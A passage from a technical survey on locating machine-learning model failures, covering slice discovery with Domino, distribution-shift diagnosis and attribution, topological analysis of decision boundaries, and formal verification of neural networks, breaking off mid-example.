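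*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for finding groups of images on which a model fails, and later work still uses it for comparison. The procedure starts with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a second network computes for each image, so that similar images get similar lists. Domino uses networks such as CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text and can also compute embeddings for phrases that are comparable with those for images. If fog makes no difference to the embedding, the procedure is unlikely to group the foggy images together.

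The next step is to cluster the photographs by their embeddings and their errors at once. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of photograph $i$, $y_i$ its label and $\hat y_i$ the model's answer. Domino looks for the clusters $j$ that maximise

$$\sum_i\log\sum_j P(j)\,P(z_i\mid j)\,P(y_i\mid j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid j)^{\gamma}$$

The method groups pictures only by how they look when $\gamma=0$, and only by type of mistake, such as missed pedestrians, when $\gamma$ is very large. Values in between favour clusters of pictures that look alike and on which the model makes the same type of mistake. Other tools draw a topological map of the predictions instead of clustering them.

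Domino then describes the cluster in words. It averages the embeddings in the cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the closest phrase from a list of thousands. Without the subtraction, a cluster of missed pedestrians might be described only as "pedestrian". Finally, the user collects new photographs that fit the description and counts the errors on them.

To measure how often such methods find the groups on which a model fails, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases with planted groups, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some groups were rare in the training data, and others had an unusual share of wrong labels. In a third kind, a shortcut gives the wrong answer, as it does for land birds on water backgrounds in the Waterbirds photographs. Some cases used simulated models whose other errors were random, because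 a real model might also fail on a group that nobody had planted, and a method would get no credit for finding it.

Domino recovered the planted group in 36% of cases, while earlier methods did so in at most 23%. For natural photographs, its first choice of phrase was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of group. On the shortcut groups, a simple baseline that only sorted predictions by type of mistake did better than Domino's clustering. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can give "a false sense of security" and tell users to keep running ordinary tests too. Because Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the planted groups, a search that found no failing groups was weak evidence that a model had none.

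Evaluations have since become somewhat more demanding. Domino's main score, precision-at-10, is the share of a cluster's ten most typical members that belong to the planted group. A method can therefore get a perfect score even if its cluster contains only ten of 200 foggy photographs. *CB-SLICE* (2026) also measures the share of the planted group that the matching cluster contains, which is 5% in this example. It compares methods including Domino, and for most of them it uses a standard clustering score to choose between 2 and 20 clusters.

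Both scores still do not penalise false groups, because they match each planted group to the best of the clusters a method proposes and ignore the rest. A method that proposes one real group and 19 false ones therefore scores as well as a method that proposes only the real one, even though an engineer would have to investigate all 20.

### Groups that fail by luck

A search for groups on which a model fails can easily find groups whose high error rates are due to chance. Twenty yes-or-no properties, such as foggy or dark, define 9,920 groups if each group can use up to three of them. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of inputs, scattered at random, and a search looks at 1,000 groups of 50 inputs each. The average group contains 2.5 errors, but each group has about a 1.2% chance of containing seven or more. The search will find about 12 groups with error rates of 14% or higher, even though the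 model is no more likely to fail on them than on other inputs.

One remedy is to demand stronger evidence. Dividing the usual 5% significance level by 1,000 means a group needs at least 11 errors in 50 to count. This removes nearly all the groups that would otherwise pass by chance, but a group with a true error rate of 15% would pass only about one time in eight.

Testing on fresh data works better, so the team collects 50 new inputs for each of the 12 worst groups and counts the errors again. With 12 tests instead of 1,000, eight errors are enough to flag a group, and a group with a true error rate of 15% is flagged about half the time. Groups that were among the worst only by chance fall back to around 5%. The original inputs are unsuitable for this check because the team used them to choose the groups, just as training data are unsuitable for estimating a model's error.

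*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) reports raw search results for language models from SliceLine, a program that searches through combinations of recorded properties. The paper lists groups with error rates from 55% to 95%. One group, from the long-document test LongBench v2, had a 93% error rate and combined a relatively short context, a high overlap between question and context, and a relatively low density of named entities. The paper presents these groups as candidates, not confirmed findings, and adds that a long combination of properties is not evidence that each property explains an error.

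*GH-ESD* adds a check that chance clusters of errors are less likely to pass. It notes that strict in-or-out group membership is sensitive to noise, and instead scores each object in an image by how well it fits a hypothesis, such as "partly hidden by fog". A failure counts as systematic if the error rises steadily with the score. If a model fails in thick fog, does somewhat better in mist and best in clear air, the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

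### From a group to a cause

If a group passes all these checks, an engineer knows where the model fails, but the name "fog" may still be misleading about why. The foggy photographs might mostly come from one camera, or from early mornings when the light is poor. New foggy photographs from the same camera at the same hour would confirm that the model fails on this group, but wouldn't show whether the cause is the fog, the camera or the light. To find out, the engineer has to change one condition at a time, for example by photographing the same road with the same camera at the same hour on a clear day.

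The same errors can have different causes that need different repairs, as in the threshold example. A planted group in the Domino benchmark may be rare, contain examples where a shortcut fails, or have wrong labels. In each case, the search returns only a cluster with a high error rate and a phrase describing it. Adding foggy examples should help if fog is rare in the training data, but may do nothing if the annotators keep missing pedestrians in fog.

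### A bound for changed data

The fog example also shows that engineers need some way to reason about data that differ from the training data. The best-known bound for this comes from Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. Let $P$ be the old distribution and $Q$ the new one, for a task with two possible answers. For every model $h$ in a class $H$,

$$R_Q(h)\le R_P(h)+\tfrac12\,d(P,Q)+\lambda$$

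The rate at which two models in $H$ disagree can change between old and new inputs. The distance $d$ is twice the largest such change for any pair. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error on old and new data that a single model in $H$ can reach.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the model that reaches $\lambda$. On new data, the error rate of $h$ is at most the error rate of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate of disagreement is at most $\tfrac12d$ higher than on old data, where the two can disagree only when one of them is wrong.

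In the fog example, suppose that some model in the class classifies every photograph correctly, so that $\lambda=0$, and that foggy and clear photographs each look the same as before. The share of fog rises by 18 percentage points, so the rate at which any two models disagree can change by at most 0.18. If two models in the class disagree on exactly the foggy photographs, then $d/2=0.18$, and the bound on the winter error is $1\%+18\%=19\%$. The true error is 10%, so the bound holds and is not extremely loose.

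Another model also has a 1% error in summer, but makes all its mistakes on clear photographs. Its winter error falls to 0.8%, while its bound is again 19%. Like the bounds on the average error, this bound does not reflect where the errors lie. It also depends on $\lambda$, which nobody can measure without labels from the new data. If the correct answers themselves have changed, $\lambda$ may be large.

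*TRACE* (2026) applies a bound of this kind to the decision of whether to replace a model with one retrained on shifted data. The bound gives an upper limit on how much error on the original data could change after the replacement. It adds two generalisation gaps to a penalty for how much the two models' outputs differ and a penalty for how far the inputs have moved. In tests on synthetic data and images, its diagnostics rose and fell with the real loss of performance, so it is useful for deciding which replacements to hold back. It assumes that the inputs have changed but the rule connecting them to the answers has not.

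### Three reasons for a fall in accuracy

Engineers can divide the fall in performance among causes if they have some labelled data from the new setting. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides it into three parts: the part due to more inputs that were already hard, the part due to a changed relation between inputs and answers, and the part due to inputs that were rare or absent in training.

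Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's expected loss on input $x$ when the answers follow the old relation, and $R_Q(x)$ the same under the new one. Comparing them makes sense only for inputs that occur in both datasets, so Cai and colleagues construct a shared distribution $S$ with density proportional to

$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of the old and new inputs. The rise in error is then

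$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{harder mix}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{new inputs}}$$

Nobody has a sample from $S$, so the method trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. It then gives more weight to old inputs that the classifier scores as likely to be new, and vice versa.

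Cai and colleagues tested this on models that use census data to predict whether a person has a job. They created each shift themselves, so they knew the right diagnosis. The table gives the rise in error in percentage points.

| Shift | Harder mix | Changed relation | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, with education left out of the inputs | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| People up to 25 only, to the general population | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
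| Too many people up to 25, to the general population | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |

In the first case, accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland, and the method correctly attributed the drop to a changed relation. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment but was not one of the model's inputs. Adding education to the inputs and retraining on West Virginia alone raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In the second case, training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

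In the third case, most of the loss falls under "new inputs", for which the suggested remedy is to collect more data. But the training set already contained people of all ages, and simply giving the older ones more weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Cai and colleagues concede that the boundary between "harder mix" and "new inputs" is somewhat arbitrary.

The fog example shows how arbitrary this split is. With 2% fog in the old data and 20% in the new, the shared distribution has about 4% fog and an error of 2%. The split attributes one point of the nine-point rise in error to "harder mix" and eight to "new inputs", although the training data contained the same kind of fog. It is safer to add the two terms and check separately whether the old data contain enough foggy examples to reweight.

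The distinction between changed inputs and a changed relation depends on how we describe the inputs. In the West Virginia case, the apparent change in the relation was really a change in the mix of education levels, which nobody had recorded. Cai and colleagues found a similar result with satellite photographs when they applied the decomposition to the features inside two networks, using the same images and labels for both. For a network with standard training, changed inputs accounted for 7.4 points of the fall in performance and a changed relation for none. For a second network, trained to give old and new images similar internal features, changed inputs accounted for 1.7 points and a changed relation for 5.3. This training shifted most of the fall from changed inputs to a changed relation, but the second network did no better on the new images.

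There is also a purely statistical way to confuse the two. Some measures test a model from one dataset on the other, and take its errors as a sign that the labelling rule has changed. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) points out that the model may simply be extrapolating badly to inputs it never saw. The paper proposes to split the information in a different way. Let $D$ record which dataset an example came from. Then

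$$I(D;X,Y)=I(D;X)+I(D;Y\mid X)$$

The term $I(D;X)$ measures how much the inputs differ, and $I(D;Y\mid X)$ measures how much the answers differ for the same input. The second term is zero if the rule relating inputs to answers is unchanged. In the paper's comparison, only this measure and another estimate of the same quantity perfectly separated changes in the inputs from changes in the rule.

This still requires the two datasets to overlap. An input that occurs in only one dataset adds nothing to $I(D;Y\mid X)$, whatever its correct answer is. Cai and colleagues state that their decomposition is invalid if the two datasets share no inputs. If an input has no counterpart in the old data, no calculation can show whether the old rule would have applied to it.

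### Dividing the blame among mechanisms

When the inputs are dozens of measurements on a patient, saying that they have changed is still vague. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) break the change down further in *Why did the Model Fail?* using a *causal graph*, a diagram of which variables influence which. A mechanism produces each variable from its direct causes, and any of these mechanisms may have changed between the two datasets.

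Two changes can make each other's effects worse, so there may be no single obvious way to divide the increase in failures between them. Suppose winter fog appears in 20% of the photographs, and a dirty lens raises the failure rate in fog from 50% to 80%.

| What changes | Error | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 0 |
| Only the weather | 10% | 9 |
| Only the lens | 1.6% | 0.6 |
| Both | 16% | 15 |

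The separate effects of the weather and the lens add up to 9.6 points, but the actual rise is 15. Zhang and colleagues use the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. It averages each change's effect over every order in which the changes could have arrived. The weather adds 9 points if it comes first and 14.4 if it comes after the lens, so its share is 11.7. The lens adds 0.6 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes after the weather, so its share is 3.3.

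For a set $C$ of $n$ mechanisms, let $v(T)$ be the change in performance when only the mechanisms in $T$ change. The share of mechanism $d$ is

$$\frac1n\sum_{T\subseteq C\setminus\{d\}}\binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1}\big(v(T\cup\{d\})-v(T)\big)$$

Most of these combinations never happened, so the method estimates them by reweighting the old data. This works only if everything that occurs in the new data also occurs in the old data.

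The shares always add up to the total, but they don't predict how much a repair will reduce the error. Cleaning the lens in winter would cut the error by 6 points, from 16% to 10%, while the lens's share is 3.3 points. An engineer choosing between repairs needs to know the reduction each one would achieve.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained it on data from hospitals in the US Midwest, after removing many of the older patients, and tested it in the South. The model's *Brier score*, the average squared difference between its predicted probabilities and what happened, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the change in age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data reduced the rise by 36.6%, and worked better than retraining on all the available data or on the few Southern patients. The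 researchers had created part of the age difference themselves, but this is still stronger evidence than a plausible attribution alone, because adding older patients reduced the error as the attribution suggested it would.

Zhang and colleagues' method assumes that the user already knows the causal graph and has measured every variable in it, because they argue that observational data cannot in general determine the direction of causation. They give an example with two variables in which a simple model's error rises by exactly the same amount whether $X$ causes $Y$ and the distribution of $X$ has shifted, or $Y$ causes $X$ and the distribution of $Y$ has shifted. The correct attribution is different in each case, but an engineer cannot tell which case applies from the size of the increase.

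### Methods that do without a full causal graph

According to *ShapShift* (2026), earlier methods either rely on assumptions about causes, the structure of the shift or the field of application, or give only a coarse breakdown. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), Feng, Singh and colleagues try to give a detailed breakdown without the full causal graph. They first divide the fall in performance between changes in the inputs and changes in the relation between inputs and outcome, and then score individual variables within each part.

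The score asks how well a change in a few variables reproduces the pattern of losses across different kinds of people. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the actual change in expected loss for people with characteristics $x$, and $\Delta_s(x)$ the change there would have been if only the variables in $s$ had shifted. The score is

$$v(s)=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[(\Delta_s-\Delta)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]}$$

The score equals 1 if the chosen variables account for the whole pattern. The method then uses Shapley values to divide the credit among individual variables. It still has to guess what "only these variables had shifted" means, for example by assuming that they come causally before the others. But a bad guess can now get a low score, whereas earlier methods took the guess as given.

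Feng and colleagues examined a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% on general patients and 53% on patients with heart failure, and most of the drop came from changes in the inputs. Comparing averages would have helped little, because nearly every variable had shifted. The method pointed to two diagnoses, one for drug-induced or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. Doctors at the hospital found this plausible, since over 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. In another case, a model that predicts whether people have public health insurance was 84% accurate in Nebraska but 66% accurate in Louisiana. There the relation between the inputs and the outcome had changed, and income was the most important variable, perhaps because living costs differ between the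 two states.

These explanations account for the overall fall in performance, but that fall may be concentrated in a few people. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, imagine a model with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. This small difference could come from a 20-point fall in a tenth of the patients. Their method, SHIFT, searches for both the affected groups and the causes of the fall.

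The user chooses the smallest group that matters and the largest acceptable fall in performance. SHIFT then tests whether any group above that size has had a larger fall, with separate tests for changes in the inputs and changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Because each test checks only whether such a group exists, it needs less data than a method that has to find the group's exact borders. It also accounts for groups that an ordinary search would flag by chance.

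If the answer is yes, SHIFT tests candidate explanations, each a shift in one or a few variables, and discards any that it finds would leave some group with an unexplained fall in performance. A human expert then decides which of the remaining variables are real causes. Singh and colleagues report that repairs guided by the results improved performance in their experiments on real data. But a variable remains on the list because the test failed to rule it out, which is weaker than evidence that it is a cause. With very few labelled examples from the new hospital, the test can rule out almost nothing, so the expert has to consider nearly every variable.

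## Describing and checking whole regions of inputs

Every method so far tests a model at sample points, so a team cannot be certain what the model does between them. The alternative is to specify what the model must do throughout a region of inputs and then check the entire region.

A labelled training set is a *point-based* specification. It requires $f(x_i)=y_i$ at each example $x_i$ and requires nothing anywhere else. A *volume-based* specification attaches each label to a region $V_i$:

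$$f(x)=y_i\quad\text{for every }x\in V_i$$

The earlier threshold model switches its answer from 0 to 1 at 0.52 instead of 0.50, but it is right at every training point. If engineers had required it to answer 1 on the whole interval from 0.50 to 0.60, it would have failed, because it answers 0 between 0.50 and 0.52.

Ledinot, Quere and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on AI-ML Safety Assurance*, propose adding volume-based specification and verification to the usual point-based kind. They argue that learned models stop improving at about one error in 1,000 inferences, and that neither fault-tolerant designs nor stricter development processes will reduce this to their goal of one in 100,000 or better. They illustrate the approach on image classification. The tools would come from topological data analysis, which studies the shape of sets of points, and set-based control theory, which tracks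 every state a machine might be in. *A Geometric Perspective on ML Safety Assurance* makes the same proposal and attributes the plateau to the geometry of fitting a function to data and to verifying the function only at points. Both works present the idea as a new field of research, so the target error rate still has to be demonstrated.

To carry out such a programme, engineers need to describe the regions and check a model on infinitely many inputs at once. Researchers have mostly used topology to describe the regions and formal verification to check the model.

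### The shape of a set of points

A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a space of a million dimensions, and almost every point in that space looks like static. The *manifold hypothesis* is that real data lie on or near a curved surface, a *manifold*, with far fewer dimensions. For example, if a camera circles a statue, one number, the camera's angle, determines every pixel, so the pictures form a closed curve with an *intrinsic dimension* of 1.

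Engineers only see a sample of points from the surface. *Persistent homology* recovers the shape from this sample. It joins every two points that are closer than some distance $\epsilon$, fills in a triangle wherever three points are all joined, and fills in higher-dimensional solids by the same rule. The result is a *simplicial complex* called the *Vietoris–Rips complex*. Its *Betti numbers* count features such as separate pieces ($\beta_0$), loops ($\beta_1$) and hollow cavities ($\beta_2$).

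Twelve points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 are 0.52 from their neighbours, so for smaller $\epsilon$ there are twelve pieces and no loop. From 0.52 the points form one piece with one loop. At 1.73 the first triangles that enclose the centre appear and fill in the loop. More points make the circle's loop last longer; with only four, it exists only from 1.41 to 2.00. Persistent homology records the scales at which each feature appears and disappears, and treats features that last over a wide range of scales as real and brief ones as noise.

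### Tracing where two classes meet

When studying errors, the interesting shape is the *decision boundary*, the surface where the answer changes from one class to another. The shapes of the classes can be a poor guide to the boundary's shape. *Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection* (Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody, 2018) gives an example in which one class has one piece and no loops, the other has two pieces and two loops, and the boundary between them has one piece and one loop.

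Their *labelled Čech complex* describes the boundary directly. Let $S$ be the sample from one class and $W$ the sample from the other. A group $\sigma$ of points from $S$ forms a simplex (an edge, a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent) if

$$\bigcap_{s\in\sigma}B_\epsilon(s)\neq\varnothing\quad\text{and}\quad\min_{w\in W}\|s-w\|\le\gamma\ \text{ for every } s\in\sigma$$

where $B_\epsilon(s)$ is the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $s$. The condition on the balls is the ordinary rule for a Čech complex, a close relative of Vietoris–Rips. The condition on distances throws out every point that has no member of the other class nearby. Only a band of points along the boundary is left, and the complex takes on the boundary's shape.

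Ramamurthy and colleagues prove that this works if there are enough data. Let $\tau$ be the largest radius for which a tube around the boundary does not run into itself, so that a sharply bent boundary has a small $\tau$. One class must have a sample within a distance $r$ of every point of the boundary, where $r<(3-\sqrt8)\,\tau\approx0.17\,\tau$, and the other class must be about as dense. For a class that makes up a share $q$ of the data, the required number of examples is roughly

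$$n>\frac{1}{qk}\left(\ln 2N+\ln\frac1\delta\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of small balls that cover the boundary, $k$ is the smallest share of the class that falls in any one ball, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. For 1,000 balls that each contain at least one in 10,000 examples of the class, with equally common classes and 95% confidence, this comes to about 212,000 examples.

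The theorem therefore requires dense data from both classes along the whole boundary. If the data has a gap at the boundary, like the one that caused the threshold model's error, the guarantee no longer holds.

The labelled Čech complex takes too long to compute on real data, so Ramamurthy and colleagues use a simpler version. It links each point to nearby points of the other class, then joins points of the same class that share such a neighbour. They also adjust the distance that counts as "nearby" to the local density of the data. In a test with 25 circular boundaries of five sizes, using the same distance everywhere made the small and large circles appear at different scales, so it was hard to tell features from noise. With the adjustment, all 25 loops lasted for about the same range of scales.

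They then applied it to networks that tell apart two handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They trained one network for each of the 45 pairs of digits and gave every network a complexity score, which adds up the pieces and loops in its boundary over all scales. They suggest choosing a ready-made network for new data by picking one whose score is close to that of the data. The data for telling 0 from 4 have a score of 479.

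| Network trained on | Complexity | Accuracy on 0 versus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 479 | 99.95% |
| 0 and 9 | 525 | 96.08% |
| 0 and 5 | 1,058 | 63.41% |

Anyone could have guessed this order without topology, because 9s look like 4s. The broader test is more convincing. Over the 45 pairs, and also on two other image collections, the five networks closest in complexity to the data did better on average than the five furthest away. The benefit came from avoiding networks more complex than the data, and among simpler networks a close match brought no advantage.

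The score is a weak guide to errors. In the paper's MNIST tables, the scores computed from true labels and from the networks' predicted labels are identical for every pair of digits, although the networks got about 0.4% of the images wrong on average. Either those mistakes did not change the scores or the same numbers were printed twice. Topology can also reveal only some kinds of error. It can show that a model has missed a separate region or filled a hole, but it cannot show that a boundary of the right shape is in the wrong place. In the threshold example, the required boundary is the single point 0.50 and the model's boundary is the single point 0.52. Each has one piece and no loops, so their Betti numbers are the same.

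*Topological structure of complex predictions* (Liu, Dey and Gleich, 2022) turns a model's predictions into a map called a *Reeb network*, which keeps more of this information than a count does. For a mountain range, a similar method cuts the landscape into bands by height, draws a dot for each connected piece of a band, and links the dots whose pieces touch. A mountain with two peaks gives two branches that merge at the pass. The paper does this for many model outputs at once, so that each connected neighbourhood of the map holds inputs with similar predictions. One demonstration maps a network that predicts the type of an Amazon product from its reviews.

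An engineer can use such a map to find where two predicted classes meet and inspect the inputs there. This narrows the search for errors, because a small displacement is enough to make the model misclassify an input near the boundary. But the map is built from the model's predictions, so someone still has to supply correct labels to find out on which side of the boundary the model is wrong.

### Predicting the size of the gap from neurons

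Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023) survey topological work on neural networks in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* and find that the largest branch studies the activity of neurons inside the network. Most topological work on neural networks does not study regions of inputs.

One example comes from some of the same researchers. Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, treat each neuron as a point. They run the training data through the network, record how strongly each neuron responds to each example, and define the distance between two neurons as

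$$d(v_i,v_j)=1-|\mathrm{corr}(v_i,v_j)|$$

Neurons that always rise and fall together are at distance 0, and unrelated ones are at distance 1. Persistent homology then lists the scales at which features of this cloud of neurons appear and vanish. A linear formula predicts the generalisation gap from simple statistics of the list, such as averages and standard deviations.

Ballester and colleagues tested the method on 96 networks of one design and 54 of another, all from a public competition on predicting generalisation, and it was competitive with the winning entries. It needs no test set, but fitting the formula requires a collection of networks with known generalisation gaps. A team short of labelled data might use it to choose among candidate models. It doesn't show which inputs a network gets wrong, because the points in this cloud are neurons and the output is one number per network.

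### How large a boundary is

Persistent homology is also harder to use on images because they have many dimensions. As the number of dimensions grows, the distances between random points become more alike, so comparing them reveals less. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, therefore measure the size of the decision boundary instead of its shape.

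They start from a formula that the mathematician Hermann Weyl published in 1939. Thicken a smooth boundary of size $A$ into a tube that reaches a small distance $\epsilon$ on either side. The volume of the tube is approximately

$$V(\epsilon)\approx2\epsilon A$$

Suppose the inputs fill a square with sides of length 1 and the boundary is a straight line across it. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the tube takes up 2% of the square. A wiggly boundary of twice the length takes up about 4%. We can therefore estimate the length of the boundary by sampling random points in the square and counting how many fall within 0.01 of it.

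In a real network, Burfitt and colleagues check whether a point is close to the boundary with a quick adversarial attack, which looks for an input within $\epsilon$ that gets a different answer. The attack can miss such an input, so the method can underestimate the share of points near the boundary. The number of random points needed does not depend on the dimension. The team used 100,000, which keeps the standard error of the estimated share below 0.2 percentage points whether the inputs have two dimensions or three thousand.

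They measured the boundary near the training examples and around points on the boundary itself, which they found by searching along straight lines between examples of different classes. They then trained networks with different amounts of *dropout*, which switches off a random share of neurons during training, and compared boundary size with test accuracy.

In convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, the boundary near the training data was smallest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best accuracy. In one set of MNIST networks, for example, it was smallest at a dropout rate of 0.3, and accuracy was best at about 0.4. Around the points between classes, though, the boundary generally grew as dropout increased. In fully connected networks, which have no built-in information about how an image is laid out, the best accuracy coincided with a minimum or maximum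 in one of the two measurements. The measurement, and whether it reached a minimum or a maximum, varied with the dataset and the training algorithm.

This supports the common intuition that smoother boundaries go with better generalisation, at least for networks suited to their task. However, a turning point is visible only after training a series of networks, and by then a test set would also have identified the best one. A boundary can also move sideways without changing size, so its size doesn't show whether it is in the right place.

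### Tests for whether classes overlap

When topological studies report that one network or layer separates the classes better than another, they often rely on comparing two curves by eye. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (Majhi, 2026) replaces this comparison with statistical tests.

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, so the pictures of cats form one cloud of points and the pictures of dogs another. Majhi reduces each list to five numbers, puts a ball of radius $r$ around every point and examines the region where the balls of the two classes overlap. He summarises that region by its *Euler characteristic*, which for a flat shape is the number of pieces minus the number of holes, so it is 2 for two separate arcs and 1 for a single band.

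To test for separation, Majhi shuffles the cat and dog labels at random 199 times and recomputes the overlap for each shuffle. If the real labels give less overlap than all 199 shuffles, the p-value is $1/200=0.005$. The test is exact, so if the labels made no difference, such a result would occur at most 0.5% of the time for a sample of any size. For cats and dogs in one 56-layer network, the separation was no better than chance after the first stage and became significant after the second.

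The Euler characteristic can miss an overlap between two classes. If they overlap in a ring, the ring's one piece and one hole give a characteristic of 0, the same as no overlap, so the classes would appear perfectly separated. Majhi therefore also computes half the smallest distance between the classes, which is the radius at which they first touch, and withholds the certificate if they have touched but the characteristic is still zero.

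Comparing one stage of training with the next produced a worse mistake. Of 12,375 tests, 5,633 showed a significant change, but during the first pass through the training data every significant change was in the wrong direction. The features were spreading out rapidly in that period, and the statistic grew with them because it had units of length. A unitless version showed 2,707 significant changes, of which 2,026 were decreases in overlap. An exact test controls how often chance alone produces a significant result, but it does not ensure that the statistic measures what the researcher intended.

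Across 111 networks, the measure ranked pairs of digits by how easily they are confused, with a rank correlation of 0.83. It therefore locates errors, but only down to pairs of classes. Majhi reports that counting how often a point's nearest neighbour belongs to the other class works equally well. The raw version of the measure also tracked test accuracy closely ($R^2=0.94$), but no better than a linear classifier trained on the same features. Majhi sees the measure's advantages as its tests and its ability to handle three or more classes at once.

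### Proving a property for every input

*Formal verification* tries to prove that a model has a stated property on every input in a set. Some methods also return an input that breaks the property. If the property is a correct requirement, that input is in the error region.

The method is easiest to see on a tiny network. Many networks use the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x)$, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Let

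$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

for inputs between 0 and 2, and suppose the output must never exceed 1.5.

*Interval arithmetic* carries a range of values through the network instead of a single value. The first term lies in $[0,2]$. Since $x-1$ lies in $[-1,1]$, the second term lies in $[0,1]$. The difference therefore lies in $[0-1,2-0]=[-1,2]$. This range is correct for every input, but it does not prove the property because 2 is above the limit. The range is too wide because the calculation treats the two terms as independent, even though the first term reaches 2 only at $x=2$, where the second is 1.

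We can fix this by splitting the inputs at $x=1$, where the second ReLU switches on. Between 0 and 1 it is off, so $f(x)=x$. Between 1 and 2 both ReLUs are on, so $f(x)=x-(x-1)=1$. The true range is therefore $[0,1]$, and the property holds. This relies on simplifying $x-(x-1)$ to 1, since interval arithmetic alone would still give $[0,2]$ on the right half. Another option is to cut the right half into smaller pieces. On a piece of width $w$, interval arithmetic gives $[1-w,\,1+w]$, so ten pieces of width 0.1 lower the upper limit to 1.1, which is enough to prove the property.

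Complete verifiers organise this search so that they always reach an answer, given enough time. They give a constraint solver the network's equations and the negation of the required property. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds. This is difficult because each ReLU can be on or off, so 300 of them have up to $2^{300}$ combinations, about $2\times10^{90}$. Good solvers rule out most of these without checking each one separately, and some researchers shorten the proofs by using an explanation of how the network works internally.

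The classic case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked properties such as a limit on the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. They proved several properties and found a counterexample to another.

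Solvers have since become much faster. The 2022 benchmarks of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, included an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Verifiers usually check image classifiers on small neighbourhoods of particular pictures, whereas the ACAS Xu properties cover large parts of the input space.

Clavière, of Collins Aerospace, has presented a way to derive a generalisation bound from formal verification. The method repeatedly divides the input space into smaller parts and uses verification to bound the error, with no statistical confidence level attached. It applies to networks that approximate a function over a few well-defined, bounded inputs.

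A partition can give such a bound. Let $g$ be the required function, and suppose that $f-g$ can change by at most 1 for each unit of $x$. Cut the inputs into cells of width 0.1 and compute the error at the centre of each. If these errors are all at most 0.02, the error at any input in the cells is at most $0.02+0.05=0.07$, because every input is within 0.05 of a centre. With cells of width 0.01 and the same errors at the centres, the limit falls to 0.025. Unlike the statistical bounds on the average error, this method covers the worst input and shows which cells have the largest errors.

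### Too many cells

Dividing each input's range from 0 to 1 into steps of 0.1 gives ten cells for one input, 100 for two and $10^{20}$ for 20. Checking $10^{20}$ cells at a billion a second would take about 3,000 years. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so it would need $10^{3072}$ cells.

Low intrinsic dimension could reduce this number. If 20 measurements all depend on two underlying quantities, the data lie on a surface that on the order of 100 cells can cover, or more if the surface is strongly curved. Statisticians have similarly found that the amount of data needed to learn a manifold depends mostly on its intrinsic dimension. But data with an intrinsic dimension of 20 would still need about $10^{20}$ cells. Engineers also have to estimate the surface from existing data, and a surface fitted to summer photographs may not pass near foggy ones. Adversarial examples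 can also lie slightly off the surface.

Another way to shrink the region is to describe the changes that matter. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, train a second network to generate variations of an image from a short code. The region to check then contains every picture the generator $G$ can make from an image $x$ with a code $z$ of limited size:

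$$\{G(x,z):\|z\|\le\epsilon\}$$

If one number in the code controlled fog and another controlled brightness, 100 cells would be enough at the same spacing, however many pixels the picture had. The guarantee would then cover fog as the generator draws it, which may differ from real fog.

Counting cells also exaggerates the difficulty, because a verifier need not use cells of equal size. Take a linear function of 20 inputs, each between 0 and 1:

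$$f(x)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{20}w_ix_i$$

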